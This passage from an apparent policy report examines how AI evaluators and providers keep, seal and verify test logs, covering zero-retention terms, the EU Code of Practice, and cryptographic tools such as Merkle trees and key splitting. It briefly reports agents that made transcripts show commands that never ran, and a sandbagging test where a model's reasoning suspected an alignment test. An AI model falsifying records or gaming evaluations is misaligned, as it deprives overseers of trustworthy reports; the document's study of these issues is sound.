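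Article 9 protects confidential information in the file, but it wasn't designed for secret test questions. Whoever supplied a document may have to identify the secrets in it, justify each claim and provide a redacted version. If they don't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. An outside institute that contributes questions should therefore mark them as confidential from the start. It is less clear how the rule applies to questions the Commission wrote itself.

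Access to the file also doesn't help if the records don't exist. Article 7 requires the provider's reply to be "correct, complete and not misleading", but the regulation sets no such standard for the evaluators' record. The Actuarial Association of Europe's call for an audit trail therefore still matters.

### Is the evaluator's own log enough?

There is a good case for relying on the evaluator's log alone, because it can contain nearly everything in the table of objections. If the outside experts can read the log in full, the provider can contest the result without having logged any prompts.

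But the evaluator alone controls this log, and a provider with no record of its own can't show that something is missing. If the evaluators made 140 runs and saved 100, the 100 transcripts will look complete. The provider could find the gap by comparing them with the number and times of requests in its access log. If the Commission had the provider switch that log off too, neither would have independent evidence of whether the transcripts were complete.

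Altered answers are slightly easier to detect than missing ones. If the provider has kept the tested version, outside experts could measure how likely that version was to write each recorded answer, much as *API-TAIL* does to catch substituted models. This might expose an invented answer, but probably not a small change to a genuine one. Allowing this check is a reason to require the provider to preserve the tested version until the case ends.

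The record needs a check even when the evaluator is honest, because an evaluator who doesn't know that a log is wrong will defend it in good faith. A regulator is unlikely to forge transcripts but may well make honest mistakes, as CAISI's experience with its own prompts shows. The agents under test can also corrupt the record, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they made transcripts show commands that hadn't run.

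Evaluators often ask outsiders to trust that they have checked for cheating. UK AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability tests and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. Such a careful statement from a competent body may be enough for a research report, but a company facing a fine would want to see the transcripts.

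CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to keep their tests private could share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. For the 100 disputed runs, an arbitrator could pick 20 at random and have the provider's engineers check the scoring. If the evaluators had scored ten of the 100 wrongly, the sample would miss all ten about one time in ten. The check would reveal up to 20 questions and keep the rest secret. It would not detect runs that the evaluators had left out of the 100.

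A neutral party could hold a copy of the evaluator's log from the day of the test, which would make later changes obvious. McCaslin and colleagues propose a related role for independent bodies, which would receive the details of a test that are too sensitive to publish and state publicly that they had seen them. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a log is unaltered without anyone else reading it. Neither a copy nor a cryptographic proof can show that the evaluator recorded every run. Checking that requires someone other than the evaluator to count the requests as they arrive, which the provider's gateway can do without storing any prompts.

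## How do evaluators and laboratories handle logs today?

Outside evaluators who don't want a provider to store their questions usually have to rely on its promise not to. The promise can be an account setting, a contract clause, or part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Each version has exceptions, and evaluators can do little to check whether the provider keeps it. They can avoid relying on a promise only by downloading the model and running it on their own machines, where that is possible.

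### Zero data retention

Providers designed zero data retention for businesses with sensitive material such as medical and financial records, and customers can't turn it on themselves. OpenAI requires customers to apply for approval and accept extra conditions. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so an evaluator that registers a new organisation for a new project has to ask again.

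Zero retention doesn't cover every feature. If a model runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days, even for a customer with zero retention. Anthropic doesn't block such features for these customers, and treats using one as a choice to step outside the arrangement. But for customers with health data, its API rejects any request that uses a feature their agreement doesn't cover. An evaluator with zero retention who tests a model's hacking skills could therefore leave exploit code with Anthropic without noticing. The evaluator can avoid this by running the model's tools on its own machines, which is compatible with zero retention.

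The exception for suspected misuse is a bigger problem for evaluators. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep prompts and answers for up to two years if its automated classifier flags them, and it always keeps the classifier's results. If the classifier flagged 150 of the 200 questions about server software, Anthropic could store those questions and the model's answers.

Anthropic may also keep data where the law requires it. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, though few evaluations would involve such images.

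Anthropic's strongest models are normally not available with zero retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company was backing away from its rule that data be kept for 30 days, after customers objected, and that a new system would "eventually" give them the same privacy as zero retention. The headline was premature, because Anthropic's documentation has since added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list of models that require 30 days of retention unless the company expressly authorises an exception. An evaluator should ask for that exception. If Anthropic refuses, the evaluator can turn on retention for a single workspace, which is a separate area within its account, and keep zero retention for its other projects.

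OpenAI took a different approach, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's. OpenAI also wants to detect misuse that shows only across many requests, but it is trying to do so without letting its staff read them. OpenAI's terms now describe three arrangements besides ordinary zero retention:

- *Zero retention with Private Safety Processing.* The customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems search it for patterns and send OpenAI only limited alerts.
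- *Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.* OpenAI stores the content itself in encrypted form, and nobody there reads it unless the law requires a review.
- *Safety Retention.* OpenAI may store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

After written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models and apply either of the last two arrangements instead. It may impose Safety Retention if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Tests of dangerous capabilities are meant to resemble such activity, so an evaluator should have OpenAI rule out Safety Retention in writing before the test starts. Private Safety Processing with the evaluator's own storage is a better fit because the evaluator keeps the content log, although OpenAI's systems still have to process the text.

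### What an evaluator can check

An evaluator can check whether its account has the zero-retention setting, but not whether the provider deletes anything, because an API response looks the same whether or not the provider saved a copy.

Anthropic's documentation describes two errors that an evaluator can use to check whether its organisation has zero retention. The API rejects requests sent directly from a web browser if the organisation has zero retention, and it returns an error if such an organisation calls Fable 5 without first turning retention on. An evaluator that gets both errors knows that the gateway is applying the setting, but not whether a classifier, a debugging tool or a backup system further along has stored the prompt.

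An evaluator that reaches a model through an intermediary has to trust both the intermediary and the model provider. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, sorts them into retention tiers based on the providers' own terms. Its "zero retention" label is therefore based on the provider's claim and doesn't confirm it. Tier names can also mislead, because OpenRouter uses "Safety Retention" for providers that may keep prompts from any request to prevent abuse, while OpenAI uses the same term for keeping flagged content.

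### Contracts with outside evaluators

Evaluators who test a model before release usually have a contract, which can override the standard terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the outside organisations that assessed GPT-5 got early versions of the model, some versions with fewer safeguards, and "zero-data retention where needed". OpenAI doesn't explain who decides when zero-data retention is needed or which organisations received it.

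OpenAI also published sample clauses from these contracts, and they mostly protect OpenAI. They count the answers of unreleased models and the evaluator's "work product" as OpenAI's confidential information. This covers much of the evaluator's own log of a pre-release test, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything from that log. None of the sample clauses limits OpenAI's storage or use of the evaluator's questions. The full contracts may contain such a limit, but the sample clauses alone would give the evaluator's test no contractual protection.

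The clauses exempt information that the evaluator can show it already had. Therefore, an evaluator who writes the questions before signing, and can prove the date, is probably in a stronger position than one who writes them during the project.

Publication rules also affect what the evaluator can prove later. Suppose an evaluator reports that an unreleased model gave dangerous help in 30 of 100 runs, and OpenAI publicly disputes the scoring. The evaluator would need OpenAI's approval to publish the transcripts in its defence. One sample clause lifts confidentiality for non-commercial research on the public version of a model, but not on a version without safeguards that OpenAI never releases. It also ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows disclosures that a law or court requires. A regulator with the right legal powers could therefore obtain the evaluator's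 log, although OpenAI would have a chance to take part in the proceedings.

Whether an evaluator can log a model's reasoning also depends on the provider. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, have had access to reasoning traces in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. With only the final answers, Apollo would have had a reassuring result and no sign that the model might have suspected a test.

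In some collaborations, the evaluator isn't trying to keep the questions secret from the provider. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, and UK AISI contributed a single method of attack that worked on all of them. In such tests, the provider has to learn how the attack works to fix the weakness. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its partnerships with UK AISI and CAISI led to concrete improvements to its systems.

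The tools an evaluator uses can also reveal its methods. UK AISI's team built its attack software with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI now asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, because a less suitable set-up can make a model look weaker than it is. But such a tool can create its own records. For example, even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep usage statistics from its coding agent, Claude Code, if the customer has left metrics logging on. An evaluator who develops a secret test with a provider's coding agent should first check that the retention terms also cover that work.

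### The EU Code of Practice

Evaluators engaged by a provider can't use the EU regulation's power to switch off logging, but the Code of Practice gives them some protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. Providers can voluntarily sign the Code to show how they comply with the AI Act.

The first draft of the Code, as The Decoder quotes it, called for independent experts to test models before release, and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final text requires providers to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the provider searches early and can't find anyone suitable. It has separate rules for tests in a full risk assessment, such as the one required before release, and for tests of models already on the market.

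Appendix 3.5 applies to the full risk assessment. Signatories promise not to undermine the integrity of an outside evaluation by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluator's express permission. This is stricter than ordinary zero retention because it has no exception for flagged prompts and covers analysis as well as storage. Read literally, it would bar a provider from running a misuse classifier on the evaluator's prompts without permission, even if the provider stored nothing.

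The more natural reading of the sentence is that storing or analysing prompts without permission undermines the evaluation. A provider could argue more narrowly that the sentence allows it to do so as long as this doesn't undermine the evaluation. The Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. That aim supports protecting the test, but a provider could also cite it to defend monitoring a dangerous test.

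The appendix applies only to inputs and outputs, so a provider can still record when an evaluator connected and how many requests it sent. The Commission's 2026 regulation doesn't make this distinction between content logs and access logs. Under the permission rule, an evaluator could also refuse to let the provider store its 200 questions but allow an automated monitor during a risky test with agents. The rule is the closest current practice to the jointly agreed logging protocol that BSA proposed.

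Measure 3.5 applies after release and is more permissive. Signatories may access, store and analyse evaluation results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they may not train models on the inputs or outputs without permission. A provider could still build a filter against the particular attacks in a safeguards test. But the measure gives evaluators better publication terms than OpenAI's sample clauses. A signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

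Another part of the Code could conflict with the limit on storage. It requires providers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. A provider that has stored nothing from an outside test can't select those samples, so the evaluator would have to supply them or let the provider keep some of the exchanges.

A promise of zero retention is no easier for an evaluator to check when it is made under the Code. The provider's report to the AI Office must describe the access that outside evaluators received, and the provider can arrange for the evaluators to submit that information directly. If the evaluators included a list of what the provider had asked to log, the AI Office would at least know what they and the provider had agreed. Someone would still have to inspect the provider's systems to find out what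 it actually stored.

### Short tests and reused questions

Evaluators often get so little time that they have to reuse old questions, which makes leaks from a log more harmful. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. With only a few weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they use existing tools and public question sets. The company may have logged those questions when it tested its previous model.

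More time would let evaluators write new questions, but 30-day retention would still pose a risk. A test of 20 business days that starts on a Monday spans 26 calendar days, so on the last day the provider would still have every question sent since the first day. The evaluator can reduce this risk by sending its most valuable questions last, which gives the provider less time to react to them before the test ends.

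Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluations, which they match to the Code's different standards for "appropriate" access:

- *AL1* combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and might suit a minor update.
- *AL2* combines grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
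- *AL3* combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest advances or when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

The levels describe what the evaluator receives, including how long it has access, but not what the provider may record. Two evaluators could both have AL2 access while one provider stores every prompt and the other stores none. The levels would be more useful if they also covered logging.

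Charnock and colleagues also describe AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the Code explains concretely when each form of access is necessary.

Evaluators also have to accept some claims about a provider's own records without seeing them. Charnock and colleagues report that in one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance helps an evaluator judge whether it may have missed something without revealing the provider's tests, but METR couldn't confirm it without seeing the internal results.

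### Shared methods and private questions

Public evaluators share their methods more readily than their questions. UK AISI has released an Engineering Playbook for running evaluations and contributed to the international network's guide. CAISI published its draft practices for comment. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes them as part of an emerging consensus among the network's members. Publishing this material lets others criticise and repeat the methods, and it doesn't reveal which questions a particular model will face.

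The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators that keeping "questions and/or answers private" reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. This works well against accidental training on material from the web, but less well against a provider that can read its logs, which may contain test questions hidden from the public. If evaluators keep only the answers private, the provider still has the questions, as with the last 50 FrontierMath problems.

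OpenAI also recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. It suggests testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before trying to solve it. For example, if a model names a file in the server software that the prompt hasn't mentioned, it has probably seen the question before. This check can reveal memorised questions, but it won't reveal training on thousands of similar questions or a filter that a provider added after reading its logs.

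Zero retention is most valuable for tests that evaluators reuse. METR, for example, runs a shared set of tasks on different models, and it retested earlier models when it expanded the set. Whenever it tests another of a provider's hosted models, it sends many of the same tasks through that provider's systems.

OpenAI's playbook lists what evaluation reports should disclose, including the model's settings, the tools, the budget and the checks for leaked questions. The list omits whether the provider could store or read the test. Evaluators could add that in a sentence, which would help readers judge how far to trust a later score on the same questions.

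### Running the model elsewhere

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an evaluator can run the whole test on its own machines. The provider then receives no prompts to log, can't identify the evaluator by its account, and can't change the copy being tested. A critic can download the same version to check the result. The Code of Practice recognises publishing a model's weights as one way to give evaluators access.

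This option has practical limits. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only as hosted services, and a downloaded model doesn't come with the filters and monitoring that protect a hosted one. An evaluator who rents computers from a cloud company may also leave an access log with that company.

The most demanding tests can be too expensive for outsiders even when the weights are public. Before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the large AI companies had the infrastructure to do so. It gave the reviewers records of the test runs and adopted some of the changes they recommended. The reviewers could improve the experiment this way, but they still relied on records that OpenAI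 had produced.

The table compares the main arrangements. Under each one, the evaluator can also keep its own log, subject to any confidentiality terms in its contract.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What record the provider keeps | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary API terms | Prompts, answers and account activity | Content log for up to 30 days, sometimes longer | The evaluator can compare it with its own log, if OpenAI shares it in time |
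| Zero data retention | Prompts and answers during processing | Access data and, at Anthropic, classifier results and possibly flagged content | Only the provider can verify deletion |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Prompts and answers, with staff access restricted | Content log for 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | Eligible customers can see when staff open a message |
| Private Safety Processing with the customer's storage | Staff see an alert's category and severity, while automated systems process the text | Alerts and access data | The evaluator can inspect its own storage but not OpenAI's systems |
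| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Prompts and answers during processing, with no analysis unless the evaluator agrees | Access data, plus any content the evaluator lets it store | Only the provider, unless the AI Office inspects its systems |
| Work on the provider's premises | Potentially everything, including drafts | System and file-access logs, and possibly content | Mainly the provider |
| Open-weight model on the evaluator's machines | Nothing, unless the evaluator shares it | None | Anyone with the questions can rerun the test, but can't tell whether the evaluator's log is complete |

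## Can a log be kept without being readable?

A log can be kept without being readable. An evaluator can give others a record of its test that they can't read without its help and that it can't later change without them noticing. The cryptography for this is old, well understood and takes little computation. It can reveal altered records and, with some extra steps, missing ones. It can't show whether the provider has secretly kept its own copy of the prompts.

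### Fixing a record without revealing it

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the text's fingerprint. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. An inventor who wanted to prove the date of an idea could deposit the document with a dating service, but the service could then read it. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed sending the service only the fingerprint. If someone later challenged the date, the inventor would produce the document, and the challenger could compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one the service had received.

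An evaluator can do the same with a test record. Suppose a regulator sends the provider the fingerprint of each transcript on the day of the test, and the provider disputes the result six months later. The regulator shows the transcripts to outside experts, who recompute the fingerprints. If anyone has changed "I won't explain" to "I will explain" since the test, that transcript's new fingerprint won't match the one the provider received.

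This is a *hash commitment*. In its simplest form, it fails to hide a record that has few possible values. If the regulator took a question from a known test with 500 items, the provider can compute the fingerprints of all 500 in a fraction of a second on a laptop and see which one matches. A record that contains only the verdict "harmless" or "dangerous" takes at most two tries.

The solution is to add a *salt*, a long random number, to each record before computing its fingerprint. With a 256-bit salt, the provider would have to try about 10⁷⁷ salts for each of the 500 questions. The regulator keeps the salt secret until it opens the record. Each record needs its own salt, because opening a record reveals its salt, and the provider could then go back to guessing any other records that shared it.

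*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment in general as a value com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a random input, here the salt. It must be *hiding*, so that com reveals nothing about m, and *binding*, so that nobody can feasibly open the same com as two different messages. The paper uses commitments to stop a company from passing an audit with one model and then switching to another. A provider could likewise commit to the weights of the version under test. An arbitrator could then check that the copy the provider preserved for a dispute is the same file, although this wouldn't prove that the file had produced the answers.

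### One fingerprint for the whole test

A test with 4,000 requests produces 4,000 fingerprints. A *Merkle tree* combines them into one. With four records, it looks like this, where H is the hash function:

```
                  root = H(h12, h34)
                 /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
         /        \              /        \
        h1        h2            h3        h4
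        |         |             |         |
    record 1   record 2     record 3   record 4
```

Each record's fingerprint is computed from the record and its salt. The regulator joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one, the *root*, is left. If the regulator later alters record 3, its fingerprint h3 changes, and so do the pair's fingerprint h34 and the root.

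To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the regulator shows the record, its salt and two further hashes, h4 and h12. An expert computes h3 from the record and salt, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If this root matches the one the provider received on the day of the test, record 3 is unchanged. The expert learns nothing about the wording of the other three records.

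Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A million records (about 2²⁰) need about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a tree of this kind on 80 million events. With 3 KB of data, their prototype could prove that an event was in the log. A simple chain, in which each hash includes the one before it, might need 800 MB for the same proof.

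The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies how the logs work. One detail worth copying is that the log adds a different prefix when it hashes a record than when it hashes a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off such a pair as a record.

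Serious evaluations last for weeks, so the log has to grow. Suppose the regulator has four records on Monday evening and eight on Tuesday evening. Tuesday's root is H(Monday's root, root of records 5 to 8). The provider already has Monday's root, so the regulator needs to send only one further hash to prove that the first four records haven't changed. Other numbers of records can require a longer proof, but a proof for a million records never exceeds 21 hashes.

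Researchers have started to propose such logs for AI. *Right to History* (2026) applies the idea to the actions of AI agents. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends it for agencies that use AI to score grant applications. Anyone with the right documents could check that the system had scored the file the applicant submitted and that nobody had edited the result, while the model stayed secret. A test of a model differs mainly in that the questions have to stay secret too.

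### Dates and witnesses

A root is of little use if only the regulator has a copy, because the regulator could alter a record and compute a new root. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a tool that records an AI system's policy decisions in a tamper-evident log. Because the tool has no outside witnesses, the paper calls it a "local evidence mechanism". In an evaluation, the provider and a neutral holder should both receive the root as soon as the regulator computes it.

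The root also needs a reliable date. A timestamping service can add the time to the root and digitally sign the result, so that anyone can check who signed it. Because the service might collude with a customer to backdate a certificate, Haber and Stornetta had it include information from the previous certificate in each new one. A backdated certificate would then contradict those that other customers already hold. To hide this, the service would have to invent a chain of false certificates longer than a suspicious challenger was willing to follow.

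The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which shows the company's current hash printed in the New York Times. Printing the hash in a newspaper leaves good evidence of what it was, because nobody can recall every copy.

A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date, though the record may be older. This proof is enough for many disputes. If the regulator timestamps its scoring rules before it sends the first prompt, the provider can't claim that the regulator wrote them after seeing the answers. An outside evaluator could timestamp its questions before signing a contract like OpenAI's, to prove that it already had them. To prove that a record is no older than the test, the evaluator can include something it couldn't have known earlier, such as the request ID that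 came back with the answer.

A date that the record's author supplies is much weaker evidence. Anthropic publishes a hash for each software flaw in its disclosure ledger, including flaws it hasn't yet reported to the software's maintainers. The "date committed" next to each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. An outsider can safely rely only on the day someone other than Anthropic first saw the hash.

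Even with several witnesses, a dishonest evaluator could send one root to the provider and a different one to the neutral holder, which is called a *split view*. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log could do the same to its users, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party unless they can compare what they see. Comparing roots is difficult to organise among the world's web browsers, but the three parties to an evaluation could do it every evening. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard, has other parties check and sign the log, and some of them may also keep a full copy.

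Crosby and Wallach point out that the keeper of a log can alter an entry undetected if it knows that nobody will audit that entry. The provider should therefore compare each new root with the last one as it arrives, instead of storing them all until there is a dispute.

### Sealing the content

Fingerprints can't replace lost transcripts. If the regulator's disk fails, or someone there deletes an embarrassing file, the provider has a root but nothing to check against it. So someone else should hold a copy of the records, which the regulator can encrypt before handing over. The regulator should include each record's salt in the encrypted copy, so that whoever decrypts the record can also check its fingerprint.

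Each record should have its own encryption key, because the parties may want to open 20 disputed transcripts without exposing the other 80. *TRUST* (2026) uses this approach in a design where many auditors each check one piece of an AI system's reasoning trace. An auditor receives the keys to that piece and, for context, to the pieces immediately before it. A Merkle root covers the whole trace.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, had already used separate keys to protect logs from intruders. Their logging machine starts with a secret number. For each entry, it derives a key from the secret and then overwrites the secret with its hash. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over the machine can't read the earlier entries or change them undetected. The fingerprints are computed from the encrypted entries, so a checker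 can verify the whole chain without reading any of it.

This scheme protects an honest owner from a later intruder, but it doesn't stop an owner who planned to cheat and saved the first secret. An evaluation therefore also needs outsiders who hold the root.

*Threshold encryption* avoids giving the decryption keys to a single party. As *VeilAudit* (2025) defines it, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but at least t of n designated holders have to cooperate to decrypt it. If the provider alone held the keys, it could read the tests, and if the neutral holder alone held them, the regulator would have to trust it completely.

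A scheme by the cryptographer Adi Shamir shows how such splitting works. It hides the key in a straight line, because two points determine a line but one point doesn't. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Suppose the key is 7. The regulator picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, and hands out three points on it:

| Holder | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
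|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Provider | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Neutral holder | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The regulator and the neutral holder can recover the key from shares 1 and 3. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the value changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. The key is the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

A single share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key fits it. The regulator's share of 10 fits a key of 0 with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to a key of 10 with a slope of 0. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime number, since anyone could try 11 keys by hand.

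Splitting keys this way is fast. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), a paper on auditing financial transactions, tested a system in which any three of five regulators could decrypt a record together. Setting up the keys took about half a second, and decryption averaged less than a fifth of a second over 30 trials.

But a plain two-of-three rule is wrong for a secret evaluation, because the provider and the neutral holder can open the tests without the regulator. One corrupt employee at the neutral holder could give the provider every question. Their shares are 2 and 5, so the slope is 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 to x = 0 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.

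A better rule is that the regulator must always take part, together with either the provider or the neutral holder. The regulator splits the key into two numbers that add up to it. It picks the first at random and keeps it, then gives the provider and the neutral holder each a copy of the second. If the key is 7 and the first number is 4, the second is 7 − 4 = 3.

| Who cooperates | Plain two-of-three rule | Regulator plus one other |
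|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | Can't open | Can't open |
| Regulator and provider | Can open | Can open |
| Regulator and neutral holder | Can open | Can open |
| Provider and neutral holder | Can open | Can't open |

Under the second rule, the provider and the neutral holder both have the number 3. Pooling their knowledge doesn't help them, because 3 is compatible with every possible key.

The regulator wrote the records, so it can read them unless it also seals its own copy. It might do that once the scoring is finished, since transcripts can contain the provider's secrets, such as a model's raw reasoning. The regulator would have to delete both the readable text and the original keys, and nobody outside could confirm that it had.

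This rule also gives the regulator a veto, which it could exercise deliberately or by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran its 2025 election with a key split among three trustees, all of whom were needed to count the votes. One trustee lost his part and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then switched to requiring only two of the three trustees, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

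The regulator can guard against such a loss by splitting its own number again among three senior officials, so that any two of them can restore it. This split wouldn't help if the regulator refused to open a record to avoid embarrassment. A jointly agreed protocol would have to specify when the regulator must cooperate and what happens to its case if it won't.

### Missing records

If the regulator logged only 100 of its 140 runs, the Merkle tree can prove that those 100 records are unaltered, but not that the log is complete.

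The simplest check is still the provider's own count of requests. It works better if the regulator signs each root together with the time and the number of entries, as Certificate Transparency logs do. Each request should have its own entry in the tree, since one agent run can involve hundreds of requests.

A stricter approach makes logging a condition of service. Web browsers can refuse a certificate that lacks a signed timestamp from a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. The timestamp commits the log's operator to adding the certificate to the tree within a fixed period, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate was added on time.

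An evaluation could work the same way. The regulator would send the neutral holder a salted fingerprint of each prompt, receive a signed receipt, and send the prompt, salt and receipt to the provider. The provider's gateway would check that all three match and refuse any prompt without a valid receipt. It would then delete the prompt and the salt. The provider would keep the receipts, which don't reveal the prompts, and could check at the end that each one appears in the tree.

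*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system called CORDE, which lets an AI service send a user's data to outsiders only after a separate ledger has confirmed a record of the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. This made tasks on a benchmark for AI agents about 0.5% slower. The user must verify that the service writes to the same ledger the user reads, because the provider could otherwise record a disclosure in one ledger and show the user another. CORDE depends on secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated computing environments designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading what is inside.

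Receipts for prompts don't stop the regulator from recording a false answer. To prevent this, the provider's gateway could sign a salted fingerprint of the prompt, the answer, the model's version label and the time, and return the signature with the answer. The regulator can't forge the signature, so it can't invent an answer, and the provider can't later deny the version label it signed. The provider doesn't have to store any text. *EigenAI* (2026) says that auditors of its system can check hashes of the request and the output, and the operator's signature, without reading either text.

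The provider could still put the wrong version label on an answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to detect this. The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to run, and returns each answer with a commitment to some of the numbers the model computed while writing it. The auditor picks answers to check at random and reveals itself only after receiving them, so the provider can't know in advance which ones need to be genuine. The auditor then demands a mathematical proof that the committed numbers are right. The provider would have to store only about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models.

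None of these methods can correct a record that was false from the start. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that a logging machine under an attacker's control will log whatever the attacker wants. Some of OpenAI's agents made transcripts show commands that hadn't run, and a sealed log would have preserved those false entries.

Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography also can't prevent deletion. It can only reveal that something is missing, which is another reason to keep sealed copies in more than one place. When the parties agree to delete old records, Crosby and Wallach's design lets the keeper of the log prove that it has deleted nothing else.

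### What length and timing reveal

Encryption hides a record's words but not its length. A refusal may take one line, while a dangerous explanation takes several pages, so a neutral holder who receives 40 sealed records of 1 KB and 100 of 20 KB could make a good guess at how often the model refused. Timestamps can also reveal when the regulator reran part of a test, and a provider who obtained them might infer which result had surprised the regulator.

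The regulator can hide the lengths by padding every record to the same size. If it pads 4,000 short exchanges to 64 KB each, they take up about 256 MB, which costs almost nothing to store. Agent transcripts vary much more in length, so padding them to one of a few standard sizes would take less storage. The padded size still leaks a little information, but far less than the exact length.

Sending the sealed records in one batch each night hides most of the timing. The receipts can't be batched this way, because the regulator needs one before each prompt. The parties therefore have to decide which matters more, proving that the log is complete or hiding the test's timing from the neutral holder. Completeness usually seems more important, because the neutral holder has little use for the timing and the provider sees it anyway when serving the requests. Shiina and colleagues leave timing leaks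 outside the scope of their design.

### The prompt in plain text

These measures protect the questions from people who read the log, but not from the provider's own servers. A prompt is encrypted on its way to the provider, but the server normally has to decrypt it before the model can answer. Any software on the server with access to the decrypted text can then copy it to another file.

Neither sealing the log nor switching it off prevents the provider from keeping a second copy. As with zero data retention, the regulator would receive the same answers whether or not a second copy existed, so it can't use these methods alone to verify from outside that the provider has kept nothing else.

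Homomorphic encryption is a partial exception. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) uses it to let an outside service check an AI agent's actions for safety without seeing the user's task or the agent's history. Something similar might let an outside monitor screen a dangerous test without learning the questions. But the method applies only to the safety check, not to the model that answers the prompt, and running a large model entirely on encrypted text would require far more computation.

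For now, the provider's hardware usually has to process the question in readable form. To rule out a second copy, the regulator would need to know exactly which software runs on that hardware and where it can send data.

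## Can a test run where neither side sees the other's secrets?

An evaluator and a provider can keep their secrets from each other during a test if it runs in a secure enclave, which even the machine's operator isn't meant to be able to read. Google DeepMind and several outside organisations did this in 2026 with one of Google's smaller models. Unlike zero data retention, an enclave lets the evaluator check in advance which software will handle its questions. But the evaluator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software, and whoever has physical access to the machine, which was Google in the 2026 test.

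### Two sets of secrets

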